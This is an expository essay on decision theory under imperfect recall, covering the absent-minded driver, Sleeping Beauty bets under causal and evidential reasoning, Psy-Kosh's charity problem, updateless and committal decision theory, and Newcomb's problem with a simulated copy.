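The numerator in step 4, 4 − 6q, is the slope of the plan's value. If he slightly changes what he does at both junctions, the plan's value changes by the sum of the effects at each junction, weighted by how often he reaches it. His credences give the junctions the same relative weights. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in general that, when credences are set by long-run frequency, someone following a plan that was best at the outset never has a reason to change only the present act.

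But a policy you never see a reason to leave may not be the best one. Suppose you will wake twice, and the second time you won't remember the first. You win $10 if you press the left button both times, $1 if you press the right button both times, and nothing otherwise. If you expect to press right on the other occasion, pressing right is the better choice now, so you can follow the $1 policy without ever seeing a reason to leave it. In his post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), Wei Dai listed this among the method's drawbacks. He also noted that a driver with no random device has no stable policy, although driving on is his best plan. Dai wondered why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each junction and carry it out. In the discussion below the post, he admitted that this procedure doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction, and that he found this unsatisfying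 as an account of belief.

Piccione and Rubinstein had a different complaint in their reply to the commentators, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They asked what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same thing. Piccione and Rubinstein conceded that the plan made in the bar is the right one to commit to, but did not think anyone had shown how a driver at a junction must reason.

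Suppose, then, that the driver treats his choice as applying to both junctions. His credence in being at the first one should also vary with p, as 1/(1 + p). A commenter on Dai's post worked out that the expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. This answer is also wrong, because when the driver plans at the bar, that p has an expected payoff of about 1.28, and the best plan has 1.33. The commenter attributed the error to double counting, since the average includes a drive through both junctions twice even though the driver receives its payoff only once.

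The driver can avoid the double counting by forming his credences in another way that Piccione and Rubinstein also thought reasonable. He takes the probability that each complete drive had in the bar and divides it equally among the junctions on that drive. On the best plan, one drive in three ends at the first exit, and the other two reach both junctions. His credence in being at the first junction is therefore 1/3 plus half of 2/3, or 2/3. Each drive keeps the probability it had in the bar, so the expected payoff of a policy for both junctions is still 4p − 3p², and he again chooses p = 2/3. But this method gives him an odd belief about his own device. If someone told him that he was at the first junction, he would give a credence of one half to exiting there, although the device makes him exit only one time in three.

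A driver who varies only his present choice also goes wrong with a credence of 2/3. Driving on has an expected value of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1, or 5/3, and exiting has an expected value of 1/3 × 4, or 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and drive on for certain. Each credence supports the best plan only when he combines it with the matching view of what his choice determines.

### Tickets at the junctions

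The plan's value at the junction, 8/5, is still higher than its value in the bar, 4/3. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry explained how a probability can change like this without new information. A passenger rides in a car she doesn't control. At each of two junctions she can't tell apart, the car exits with probability one half. At the start and at every junction, someone offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits.

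At the start, the chance that the car will pass both is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average and she refuses it. At a junction, she gives credence 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second. Her credence that the car will pass both exits is 2/3 × 1/4 + ... but from the first junction the chance is still 1/4 and from the second it is 1/2, so the total is

 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. The ticket now gains $3.33 on average, and she buys it.

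She is right both times. If she buys at every junction, she holds one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time. On average she gains

½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5.

A ticket bought at the first junction is as bad as one bought at the start, but a ticket bought at the second junction is good enough to make up for it. She cannot buy the second ticket without buying the first. The junction credence of 1/3 gives the right price for a ticket offered once per junction, and the credence of 1/4 for one offered once per journey.

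### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which philosophers have argued over since Elga published it in 2000, has the same structure. Experimenters put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

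Elga answered 1/3. By his principle of Indifference, Beauty should give equal credence to "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails". If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. So she should also give equal credence to "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails", which means all three get 1/3. David Lewis answered 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing that bears on the coin. (Self-indication leads to 1/3, and self-sampling to 1/2.) Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, Lewis would have her raise her credence in heads to 2/3, while other halfers, called "double halfers", would have her keep it at 1/2.

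In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning makes the probability of heads 1/3. But he argues that if she is to update her Sunday beliefs in the way that maximizes the expected accuracy of her new ones, she should wake up with a credence of 1/2. An ideal reasoner would never have to choose between these standards, because she would never lose information.

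### Four ways to price a bet

Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that her gains and losses are added together. If she always buys, she loses x dollars on heads. On tails she buys two tickets and gains 2(1 − x) dollars. Her expected gain is therefore ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy whenever the price is below 2/3 of a dollar.

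When she wakes, a causal decision theorist counts only the ticket in front of her, since buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys now, she also buys at the other awakening, if there is one. Their calculations are:

- CDT with credence 1/3 in heads: 2/3 − x;
- CDT with credence 1/2 in heads: 1/2 − x;
- EDT with credence 1/2 in heads: ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 1.5x;
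- EDT with credence 1/3 in heads: ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), or 4/3 − 5x/3.

| Highest price Beauty will pay | Credence 1/2 in heads | Credence 1/3 in heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both follow the best policy. The causal halfer ignores the second ticket, so she turns down good bets. At a price of 60 cents, she gives up an average gain of 10 cents. The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in the number of tickets, so she buys at 75 cents and loses 12.5 cents on average.

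A bookmaker who knows how a person reasons can also make her losses certain with a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together must lose money. The evidential thirder who buys at 75 cents loses 75 cents on heads and gains 50 cents on tails. On Sunday, the bookmaker also sells her an even bet that wins 60 cents on heads and loses 60 cents on tails, which she considers fair. In total she loses 15 cents on heads and 10 cents on tails. A similar pair of bets works against the causal halfer. At each awakening she will sell a tails ticket for 60 cents, since she thinks it is worth 50, so she gains 60 cents on heads and loses 80 cents on tails. If on Sunday she also took an even bet of 70 cents on tails, she loses 10 cents either way.

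The philosopher Rachael Briggs worked out this pattern in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), concluding that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein had come close to it in 1997. One of their examples has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. They showed that a halfer offered a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails will accept it each time she wakes, and lose 45 cents on average. But she accepts only if she counts one bet at a time. An evidential halfer would notice that she loses $2 on tails, because she bets twice, and would refuse. The example is an argument against combining the halfer's credence with causal reasoning, not against the credence itself.

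### What a bet reveals

Philosophers have often defined a credence by the odds at which someone would bet. On that definition, a Beauty who pays up to 2/3 for the ticket has a credence of 1/3 in heads. But an evidential halfer pays the same, so we can't infer Beauty's credence from her bet without also knowing her decision theory. *Bayesian Beauty* notes that philosophers commonly tell halfers not to bet at the odds that match their beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with the betting definition. A halfer can answer that the ticket isn't a simple bet on the coin, because the result of the toss also determines how many tickets she buys.

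CDT and EDT can disagree even when nobody disputes the credences, as they do about Lewis's two prisoners. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* links this disagreement to Beauty's bets through a similar case in which the other player is your clone.

Changing the rule for sizing bets doesn't settle which probability Beauty should hold either. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) objects that the literature on Beauty's bets uniformly assumes that she maximizes expected value. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler instead maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, which makes it grow fastest over many bets. Suppose Beauty may stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. Following this policy changes the expected logarithm of her wealth by ½ log(1 − f) + ½ × 2 log(1 + f), which is highest when f is 1/3. For an ordinary bet at even odds, the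 Kelly stake is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so a stake of 1/3 corresponds to the thirder's probability of 2/3 for tails. But an evidential halfer who counts both awakenings maximizes the same expression, so she also stakes 1/3.

Briggs also tried to settle the question without bets, by scoring credences for how close they come to the truth, and found that the result again depended on the choice of decision theory. Beauty holds her belief twice if the coin lands tails, so the score depends on how we count it. If we add up her squared errors over all her awakenings, the best credence in heads is 1/3, because her error counts twice if the coin lands tails. If we average the errors within each outcome of the toss, the best credence is 1/2.

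Briggs found one consideration in favor of thirders that does not rest on scores or bets. Suppose each awakening takes place in a room with a random number from 1 to 1,000 on the wall, and Beauty sees 417. The number has nothing to do with the coin. But under the halfer rule that Briggs examined, she should rule out the possibilities in which she never sees 417 and keep her Sunday odds among the rest. She is nearly twice as likely to see 417 if she wakes twice, so her credence in heads drops from one half to just over 1/3. A thirder's credence stays the same. However, the evidential halfer's betting hardly changes, so it does not reveal the large change in her credence. If buying a ticket in room 417 tells her nothing about what she does in rooms with other numbers, she now counts only one ticket if the coin lands tails, instead of two, and the most she will pay is still about 2/3.

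### Results for imperfect recall in general

The two successful pairings carry over to games with more moves and more complicated kinds of forgetting. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied the general question in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022). A "de se" choice is one made from within the situation by someone who may not know where in it she is. With two co-authors, they then defined two equilibrium concepts, one for each pairing, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). A policy is an equilibrium if the player has no reason to deviate from it when she has to act. One concept combines CDT with "generalized thirding", which sets credences by how often each position comes up. The other combines EDT with "generalized double halving", which keeps the original odds among the courses of play that include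 the present situation.

The policy that is best at the outset passes both tests. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for the causal test. It passes the evidential test because a deviation changes what the player does at every instance in her state of information, and her credences give each course of play its original weight. Any deviation that looked like an improvement would therefore also have improved the original plan. In games without absentmindedness, the two tests coincide because no course of play contains the same situation twice, so there is no second instance on which CDT and EDT could differ.

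Neither test guarantees the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a player moves twice and forgets her first move before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times, but if she expects to go left at the second move, she has reason to go left at the first, and if she believes she went left at the first, she has reason to go left at the second. Because she has different information at each move, EDT does not automatically lead her to the best plan, as it would have led the person who settled for $1 by pressing the right button twice.

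The causal test has the advantage that some policy always passes it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game with imperfect recall has a CDT equilibrium, even with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, may not exist when forgetful players randomize at the moment of choice. Nash equilibrium is a stronger requirement because it rules out any better policy for the whole game, not just any better act at the present moment.

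Finding the best policy can also be hard. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) cites a proof by Koller and Megiddo that computing Nash equilibria in these games is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. It also treats one forgetful player as equivalent to a team whose members share a goal but not their information, like partners bidding at bridge. The mathematician John Isbell suggested a similar reading in 1957, in which an organization must give simple instructions to many agents.

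Conitzer has since raised a problem for the evidential pairing. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*,

 built a variant of the puzzle, five years after Briggs's paper, in which evidential decision theorists lose for certain whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument needs one further premise, that Beauty's choice can be evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information.

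A case with colored rooms shows how such a loss can arise. The experimenters always wake Beauty twice. On heads, one awakening is in a white room and the other in a black room. On tails, one is in a gray room and the other is in a white or a black room, with equal probability. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, someone offers her a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails. If she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 2/3, because the number of awakenings no longer depends on the coin. Taken alone, the bet is worth ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3, or about −$0.33, so a causal decision theorist refuses it.

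An evidential decision theorist may reason that white and black rooms are mirror images, so if she accepts the bet in one, she would accept it in the other. She would then win twice on heads, so the bet seems to be worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3, or about $0.33. She therefore accepts in rooms of both colors, winning $2 in total on heads and losing $3 on tails. If on Sunday she also bet $2.50 on tails at even odds, she ends up 50 cents poorer however the coin lands.

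She could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but that is hard to maintain if she knows she reasons the same way in both. She could also decline to update on the color. With Sunday's even odds, accepting in both colors is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3, or −$0.50, so she would turn the bet down.

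## Choosing one policy for everyone who cannot tell who they are

The Beauty who turns down the colored-room bet ignores the color of her walls and follows the plan that was best at Sunday's odds. Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats every choice this way. Someone who follows it finds the best policy and does what it prescribes for anyone who knows what she knows. She doesn't work out how likely heads is given what she can see, or how likely she is to be Bob.

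### The procedure

Written out in full, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the policies. Each one assigns an act to every state of information that the chooser might be in.
2. Take one policy and look through all the possible worlds for the instances it would bind. Include anything else whose behavior depends on theirs, such as a prediction of what they will do.
3. Work out how each world would go, from beginning to end, if all of those instances followed the policy.
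4. Multiply the utility of each world's history by the probability that the world had before the chooser observed anything, and add up the results.
5. Do the same for every other policy, pick the one with the highest total, and perform the act that it assigns to the chooser's present information.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

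where f is a policy, E is a complete course of events, M(f, E) is the probability that E comes about if f is the policy, and U(E) is the utility of E. The sum runs over every E. What the chooser has observed appears nowhere in the formula. She needs it only afterwards, to look up what the winning policy prescribes for her.

The chooser still uses her evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Wei Dai gave the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one without putting them back, and before each draw the chooser states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the color that came up. If the first ball is red, her next answer matters only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. A logarithmic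 score is highest on average when the stated probability matches the frequency, so the best policy has her say 4/9, the same answer she would reach by ordinary updating.

The two methods can disagree when her act also matters in worlds that her evidence counts against, for instance because someone else is in her position there. They can also disagree when several instances perform the act together, because a calculation made for one instance may miscount the act's effects.

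### From the oracle to UDT

Steps 2 and 3 go back to the oracle that Dai described in February 2001, which found all its instances and worked out what would follow if they all gave the same answer. Anthropic reasoning needs a reference class, and although nobody could agree on who belonged in it, most proposals left out anything that wasn't conscious. Dai made the oracle unconscious so that it couldn't reason in this way, but it could still answer questions well. He suggested that conscious choosers could use the same procedure instead of anthropic reasoning.

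Mallah objected that anthropic reasoning is for finding things out, while decision theory is for getting what you want. Dai answered that nothing would constrain anthropic reasoning if it were cut off from decisions: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." Mallah also pointed out that the oracle looks only for instances with significant measure, which reintroduced measure. Dai held that a chooser may care about any feature of the whole collection of worlds, provided that the goal is well defined and doesn't defeat itself. On this view, measure can still affect a decision because the chooser cares about it, without being evidence about who she is.

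Eight years later Dai turned the idea into a decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He wrote it for the design of an artificial intelligence, so the chooser is a piece of code. It takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Every program that runs the same code on the same input will get the same output, and so will any program running different code that must logically agree with it. The code should therefore choose the output that gives the best results across all these programs.

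If amnesia has left Alice and Bob reasoning identically, they are two runs of the same calculation. This is easy to accept for exact copies, but with strangers who merely think alike, the chooser has to judge how closely their reasoning follows hers. Dai had no method for judging this, so he used a "mathematical intuition" instead and called the matter an open problem.

The 2009 version compared outputs only for the one input that the code had received, and Dai later changed it to compare whole policies. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, explained why this change was needed in the discussion of his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. He puts another Alice and Bob in separate rooms with two buttons each. An experimenter tells each which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Someone told to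 press button 1 can't work out what would happen if everyone with that instruction obeyed, because the other person may have a different one. She has to evaluate the policy "press the button they tell you to press", which covers both instructions.

### Both versions of Alice and Bob

In Dai's single round, the presser has the same information whoever she is, so a policy is a probability r of pressing button 2. Alice expects 19r − 9 dollars and Bob expects −r − 9. Both amounts are linear in r, so randomizing can't beat the better of the two plain policies, although it could for the absent-minded driver. If Alice's money has weight a and Bob's has weight b, "press 2" is worth 10a − 10b and "press 1" is worth −9a − 9b, so "press 2" is better if b is less than 19 times a.

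The same ratio of 19 to 1 determined which button to press when the presser used her credence about who she was. UDT keeps the ratio but applies it to how much each person's money matters, which the theory does not specify. Someone who weighs the two people equally presses button 2. Someone who thinks that Bob's money matters 99 times as much, because 99 machines run him, compares −980 with −900 and presses button 1.

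With two rounds, and a presser who knows which round it is, there are four policies:

| Button in round 1, then round 2 | Alice's total | Bob's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | −$18 | −$18 | −$36 |
| 1, then 2 | −$19 | +$1 | −$18 |
| 2, then 1 | +$1 | −$19 | −$18 |
| 2, then 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As long as the weights stay the same in both rounds, "1, then 1" can never be the best policy, since both people prefer "2, then 2". Pressing 2 throughout is best unless one person's money counts for more than 19 times the other's, and in that case one of the two mixed policies wins. Pressers who follow their credences of 0.99 end up with "1, then 1" only because those credences shift the greater weight from Bob to Alice between rounds. (A chooser could still arrive at "1, then 1" if she cared about something other than the money, such as the number of machines on which a loss hurts at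 the time.)

### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky published a puzzle in 2009 in which a chooser who updates goes against her earlier plan, even though she cares about all her copies equally. Someone makes twenty copies of you while you sleep. A binary digit of pi that you have never looked up serves as a coin toss. On heads, eighteen copies wake up in green rooms and two in red rooms, and on tails it is the other way round. Everyone in a green room must then say whether each copy in a green room should receive $1 and each copy in a red room should lose $3. The exchange goes ahead only if they all say yes.

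Before you go to sleep, the policy of saying yes is worth

½ × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + ½ × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20.

You would want all your copies to say no. But a copy who wakes up in a green room and updates on its color gives heads a probability of 0.9. She calculates an expected gain of 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so she says yes, and so does everyone else in a green room.

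Yudkowsky first suspected that the money was the problem, because the number of people who collect it varies with the coin, so he replaced it with a single outcome that every copy wants equally. In this version, the copies care only about paperclips, and a unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Saying yes loses one paperclip on average by the original odds, but seems to gain 0.6 of a paperclip after the update.

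He concluded that a chooser who foresaw this would want her later selves not to update on such evidence. But he found this hard to accept, because the same kind of update lets us dismiss the idea that we are Boltzmann brains. Dai replied that for someone who follows UDT, "am I a Boltzmann brain?" has no single answer, because her policy determines what both the ordinary person and the Boltzmann brain do. She can ignore the brains because most of the good her policy can do doesn't depend on them.

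A commenter called Psy-Kosh then showed that the puzzle does not need copies. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people draw marbles from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green faces the same question as before. A person with a green marble should clearly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. The problem in Yudkowsky's puzzle was therefore not specific to reasoning about one's own existence.

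### Ten people and one donation

The version usually discussed under Psy-Kosh's name concerns a gift to charity. Ten people who all want the charity to get as much as possible go into separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. On heads she picks one of them at random to be a decider, and on tails she picks nine. She tells each person only whether they are a decider, then asks each decider to say yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, she gives $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, she gives $700 either way. If they disagree, she gives nothing.

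If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, they would choose no, because it is worth $700 and a unanimous yes is worth only ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000, or $550. But if you then learn that you are a decider, your probability for tails rises to 0.9, because you had one chance in ten of becoming a decider on heads and nine in ten on tails. A unanimous yes now seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $910. Groups whose members act on this calculation raise $150 less on average than groups that stick to no.

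A contributor to the discussion *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* traced the problem to who gets to decide. After everyone has updated, deciders believe the coin landed tails and the others believe it landed heads. There are nine deciders on tails and one on heads, so nine of the ten people are right either way. But on heads, which comes up half the time, the one person who is wrong makes the decision.

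If all ten people adopt the policy of saying yes and play many times, the donations will average $910 on the occasions when you are a decider, so the contributor went too far in inferring that this figure is false. On the occasions when you aren't a decider, the donations will average 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190, which makes the overall average $550. You would like everyone to say yes when you are a decider and no when you aren't, which would bring in $805 on average. No shared policy can do that, because the other deciders don't know whether you are one of them.

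Another reply, in *Has anyone solved Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, keeps the updated probabilities but divides the result among the deciders. A decider on tails shares the decision with eight others, so her answer should count for only a ninth of the result. Yes is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9, or $110, and no is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9, or $140, so she says no. The two values are in the same ratio as $550 and $700. Nick Bostrom had suggested the same correction to Yudkowsky for the paperclips, and Yudkowsky at first disliked it. A copy in a green room is one of eighteen on heads and one of two on tails, so yes is worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2, or −0.1 of a paperclip.

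The correction works for the same reason as sharing one payment among 91 copies did in Dai's die example. As an account of what each decider does, it is less convincing, because any one of the nine can reduce a $1,000 donation to nothing by dissenting. A causal decision theorist would look at that power directly. She keeps her updated probability of 0.9 for tails and considers only her own answer:

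| | Any other deciders say yes | Any other deciders say no |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes | $910 | $10 |
| She says no | $70 | $700 |

She should say whatever she expects the others to say. More exactly, if the others always agree among themselves, she should say yes only if the chance that they will say yes is above about 45%. Her update does no harm if she trusts the others to keep to the plan. The trouble comes when she also thinks that everyone will answer as she does. The same combination made the evidential thirder pay too much for Beauty's tickets.

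The answer also depends on there being one donation that everybody values equally. If each decider's answer controlled a separate donation, the policy of saying yes would raise ½ × $100 + ½ × $9,000, or $4,550, against $3,500 for no, and yes would be the better answer both before and after the update. If instead you valued the money only when you had a part in the decision, saying yes would be worth 0.05 × $100 + 0.45 × $1,000, or $455, to you before the toss, and saying no would be worth $350. You would then favor yes from the start and would not change your mind. A comment on *Outlawing Anthropics*, a later post named after Yudkowsky's puzzle, likewise begins with the question of what the chooser cares about. A copy who wants gains only for her own body and its future is in a different position from one who wants them for all twenty copies.

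### When everyone wants the same thing

The decider in the table needs some reason to expect the others to say no, and Slepnev gave one in his post. Suppose that all the players in a game have the same utility function, and take the combination of policies with the highest expected utility. If one player changed her policy while the others kept theirs, expected utility could not rise, so this combination is a Nash equilibrium. A player can therefore adopt her part of it without first establishing that the others follow UDT. If they are rational and want what she wants, they have no motive to depart from it.

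But there can be other equilibria. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a unanimous yes is also stable, because a lone no would do harm. When a commenter pointed this out, Slepnev agreed that you can't ignore what the others do, but are justified in assuming they will follow the best policy. He added that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified form of UDT, gives a larger version that shows how firmly a group can get stuck. A coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. On heads, the organizer asks each of a million people to name a side, and on tails she asks one of them at random. They all want the same good outcome, which comes about only if everyone she asks names the side that came up. If they all plan to say tails, they succeed 99.9% of the time. But anyone who is asked should be about 1,000 to 1 confident of heads, because on tails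 the organizer would almost certainly have asked someone else. If they all act on that belief and say heads, they succeed 0.1% of the time.

If everyone plans to say heads and n of them change to tails, the chance of success becomes 0.999 × n/1,000,000. One person changing lowers it from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and the change improves it only when more than 1,001 people make it. Each person who acts alone therefore has reason to stay with the bad policy. UDT avoids this by comparing whole policies, but it helps only if enough people make the comparison. If two policies tie for best, people who can't talk to each other also need some way to pick the same one.

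The proof works only if everyone shares a utility function. Lewis's two prisoners get the most in total if both leave their $1,000, but each gains by taking his own, so the best combination for the pair is not an equilibrium.

For Alice and Bob, the premise holds if both want the largest total. In the single round, "press 2" is then the best policy they can share. Suppose a presser considers changing only her own button. Switching to button 1 lowers the total by $19 if she is Alice and raises it by $1 if she is Bob, so with a credence of q in being Bob, she expects the switch to change the total by 20q − 19 dollars. If she counts each person once, q is one half, and she keeps to the policy because she expects switching to lose $9. If she counts machines, q is 0.99, and she abandons the policy because she expects switching to gain 80 cents.

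### Whether an old plan still binds

Someone may accept that answering "no" was the best policy before the toss and still ask why that should matter now. She has since learned that she is a decider, so the odds that favored "no" are no longer her odds. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) examines more generally how much it counts against a decision theory that its followers would have liked to commit themselves in advance.

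One of his cases comes from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and has offered them all after two minutes. She values each piece by its size, starting with ½ for the first. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking it. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to stopping after some large number of pieces.

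Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that nothing was wrong with Eve's reasoning, and that she merely lacked the useful ability to bind herself. This view relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which holds that a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because a case in which Eve can bind herself is a different case, with more options. Her doing well in that case doesn't justify what the theory recommends when she can't bind herself.

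Meacham constructs a theory that does better without the power to bind oneself, so lacking that power is not a fair excuse for doing worse. His "committal decision theory" ranks comprehensive strategies, which are rules for what to do in every decision problem, by the chooser's initial credences and utilities. She should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. She acts as she would have bound herself to act, without needing willpower or an actual promise. This is very close to UDT, although Meacham reached it from a different literature and without considering copies or amnesia.

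His theory also protects people from losing money by updating. In another of Arntzenius's cases, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An evidential decision theorist who hears that she will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one who hears that she will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, with an expected loss of $7 over the ten games. Before the first prediction, she would have committed herself to betting on the Yankees every time, with an expected gain of $7.

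Meacham considers the objection to committal decision theory that a chooser should do what seems reasonable given her present credences. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection assumes the point at issue. If it means what committal decision theory recommends, a chooser who follows that theory is already doing it. The only remaining question is which theory gives better verdicts across the cases, and he does not claim that his own is clearly better. For example, it would recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar on the basis of an excellent plan not to drink, even if she expects to break the plan.

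It would also have you take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and you can see the million dollars. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice is to take both, because you are then guaranteed $1,000 more. On his view, a policy can be good to have and still prescribe an irrational act.

The main argument on the other side is about consistency over time. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, points out that followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, though they would have seen the value of paying if asked before the coin fell. People who expect to act against their own present judgement have a reason to change how they make decisions. A defender of the standard theories can accept this and answer, as Schwarz would, that a reason to become someone who pays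 is not a reason to pay once the chance of a reward has gone.

This answer works best for the transparent boxes, where the million is in plain sight and nobody is still waiting to learn whether it will be there. Psy-Kosh's decider may have left the standpoint from which a unanimous yes was worth $550, but other people may now occupy one from which it is worth even less. Anyone who isn't a decider expects only $190 from a unanimous yes and hopes that the deciders will say no. All ten people want the same thing, so she can't dismiss that hope as a conflicting interest. Alice's position is similar. When she presses button 1 because she thinks she is probably Bob, she neglects the standpoint of Alice, which she herself still occupies, and she loses $19 as a result.

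Someone who accepts this must still say which prior probabilities to use in choosing the policy. Meacham mentions the credences the chooser started life with, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, and the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. The choice may make little difference for one person, but Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that it becomes a serious problem for a group, because people who each set aside what they have learned may not arrive at the same prior. Psy-Kosh's ten people avoid this problem only because they all agree that the coin is fair. If one of them had started out 70% confident of tails, she would have expected the policy of saying yes to raise $730, and she would have said yes while the others said no. The charity would then have received nothing whenever the organizer picked her along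 with any of the others.

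## Newcomb's problem when you may be the predictor's copy

Someone who follows UDT takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because she treats the prediction as depending on her policy. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because she believes the predictor filled them before she chose. She may be wrong about that if the predictor works by running a copy of her mind and watching what it chooses. The copy also thinks it is standing in front of two boxes, so she can't rule out that she is the copy, and the predictor fills the real boxes only after the copy has chosen.

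The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he says he thinks a reliable predictor would need a copy of you because you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. The predictor would therefore have to know almost everything about you. The statistician Radford Neal had the same idea about twenty years before he described it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it.

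### A copy that cares about the original

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the case out in full. He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Suppose there is one copy, and that whichever of the two you are, you want the original to end up with as much money as possible. The original's winnings are then:

| | You are the original; the copy took one box | You are the original; the copy took both | You are the copy; the original will take one box | You are the copy; the original will take both |
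|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are the original, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the copy did. If you are the copy, it is $1,000,000 worse whatever the original will do. A causal decision theorist therefore has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities. By Elga's principle, her credence in being the copy should be one half. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one has an expected gain of

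½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so she takes one box.

Her exact credence in being the copy hardly matters, because taking one box is better whenever that credence is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Someone who agrees with Weatherson that the credence should be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, would also take one box.

Under EDT, the gain from taking one box instead of two is $999,000 if the prediction is always right, because the chooser treats her choice as evidence of what the other instance does. This is twice the causal figure because each of the two instances adds $499,500 by switching to one box. If both switch, the original gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

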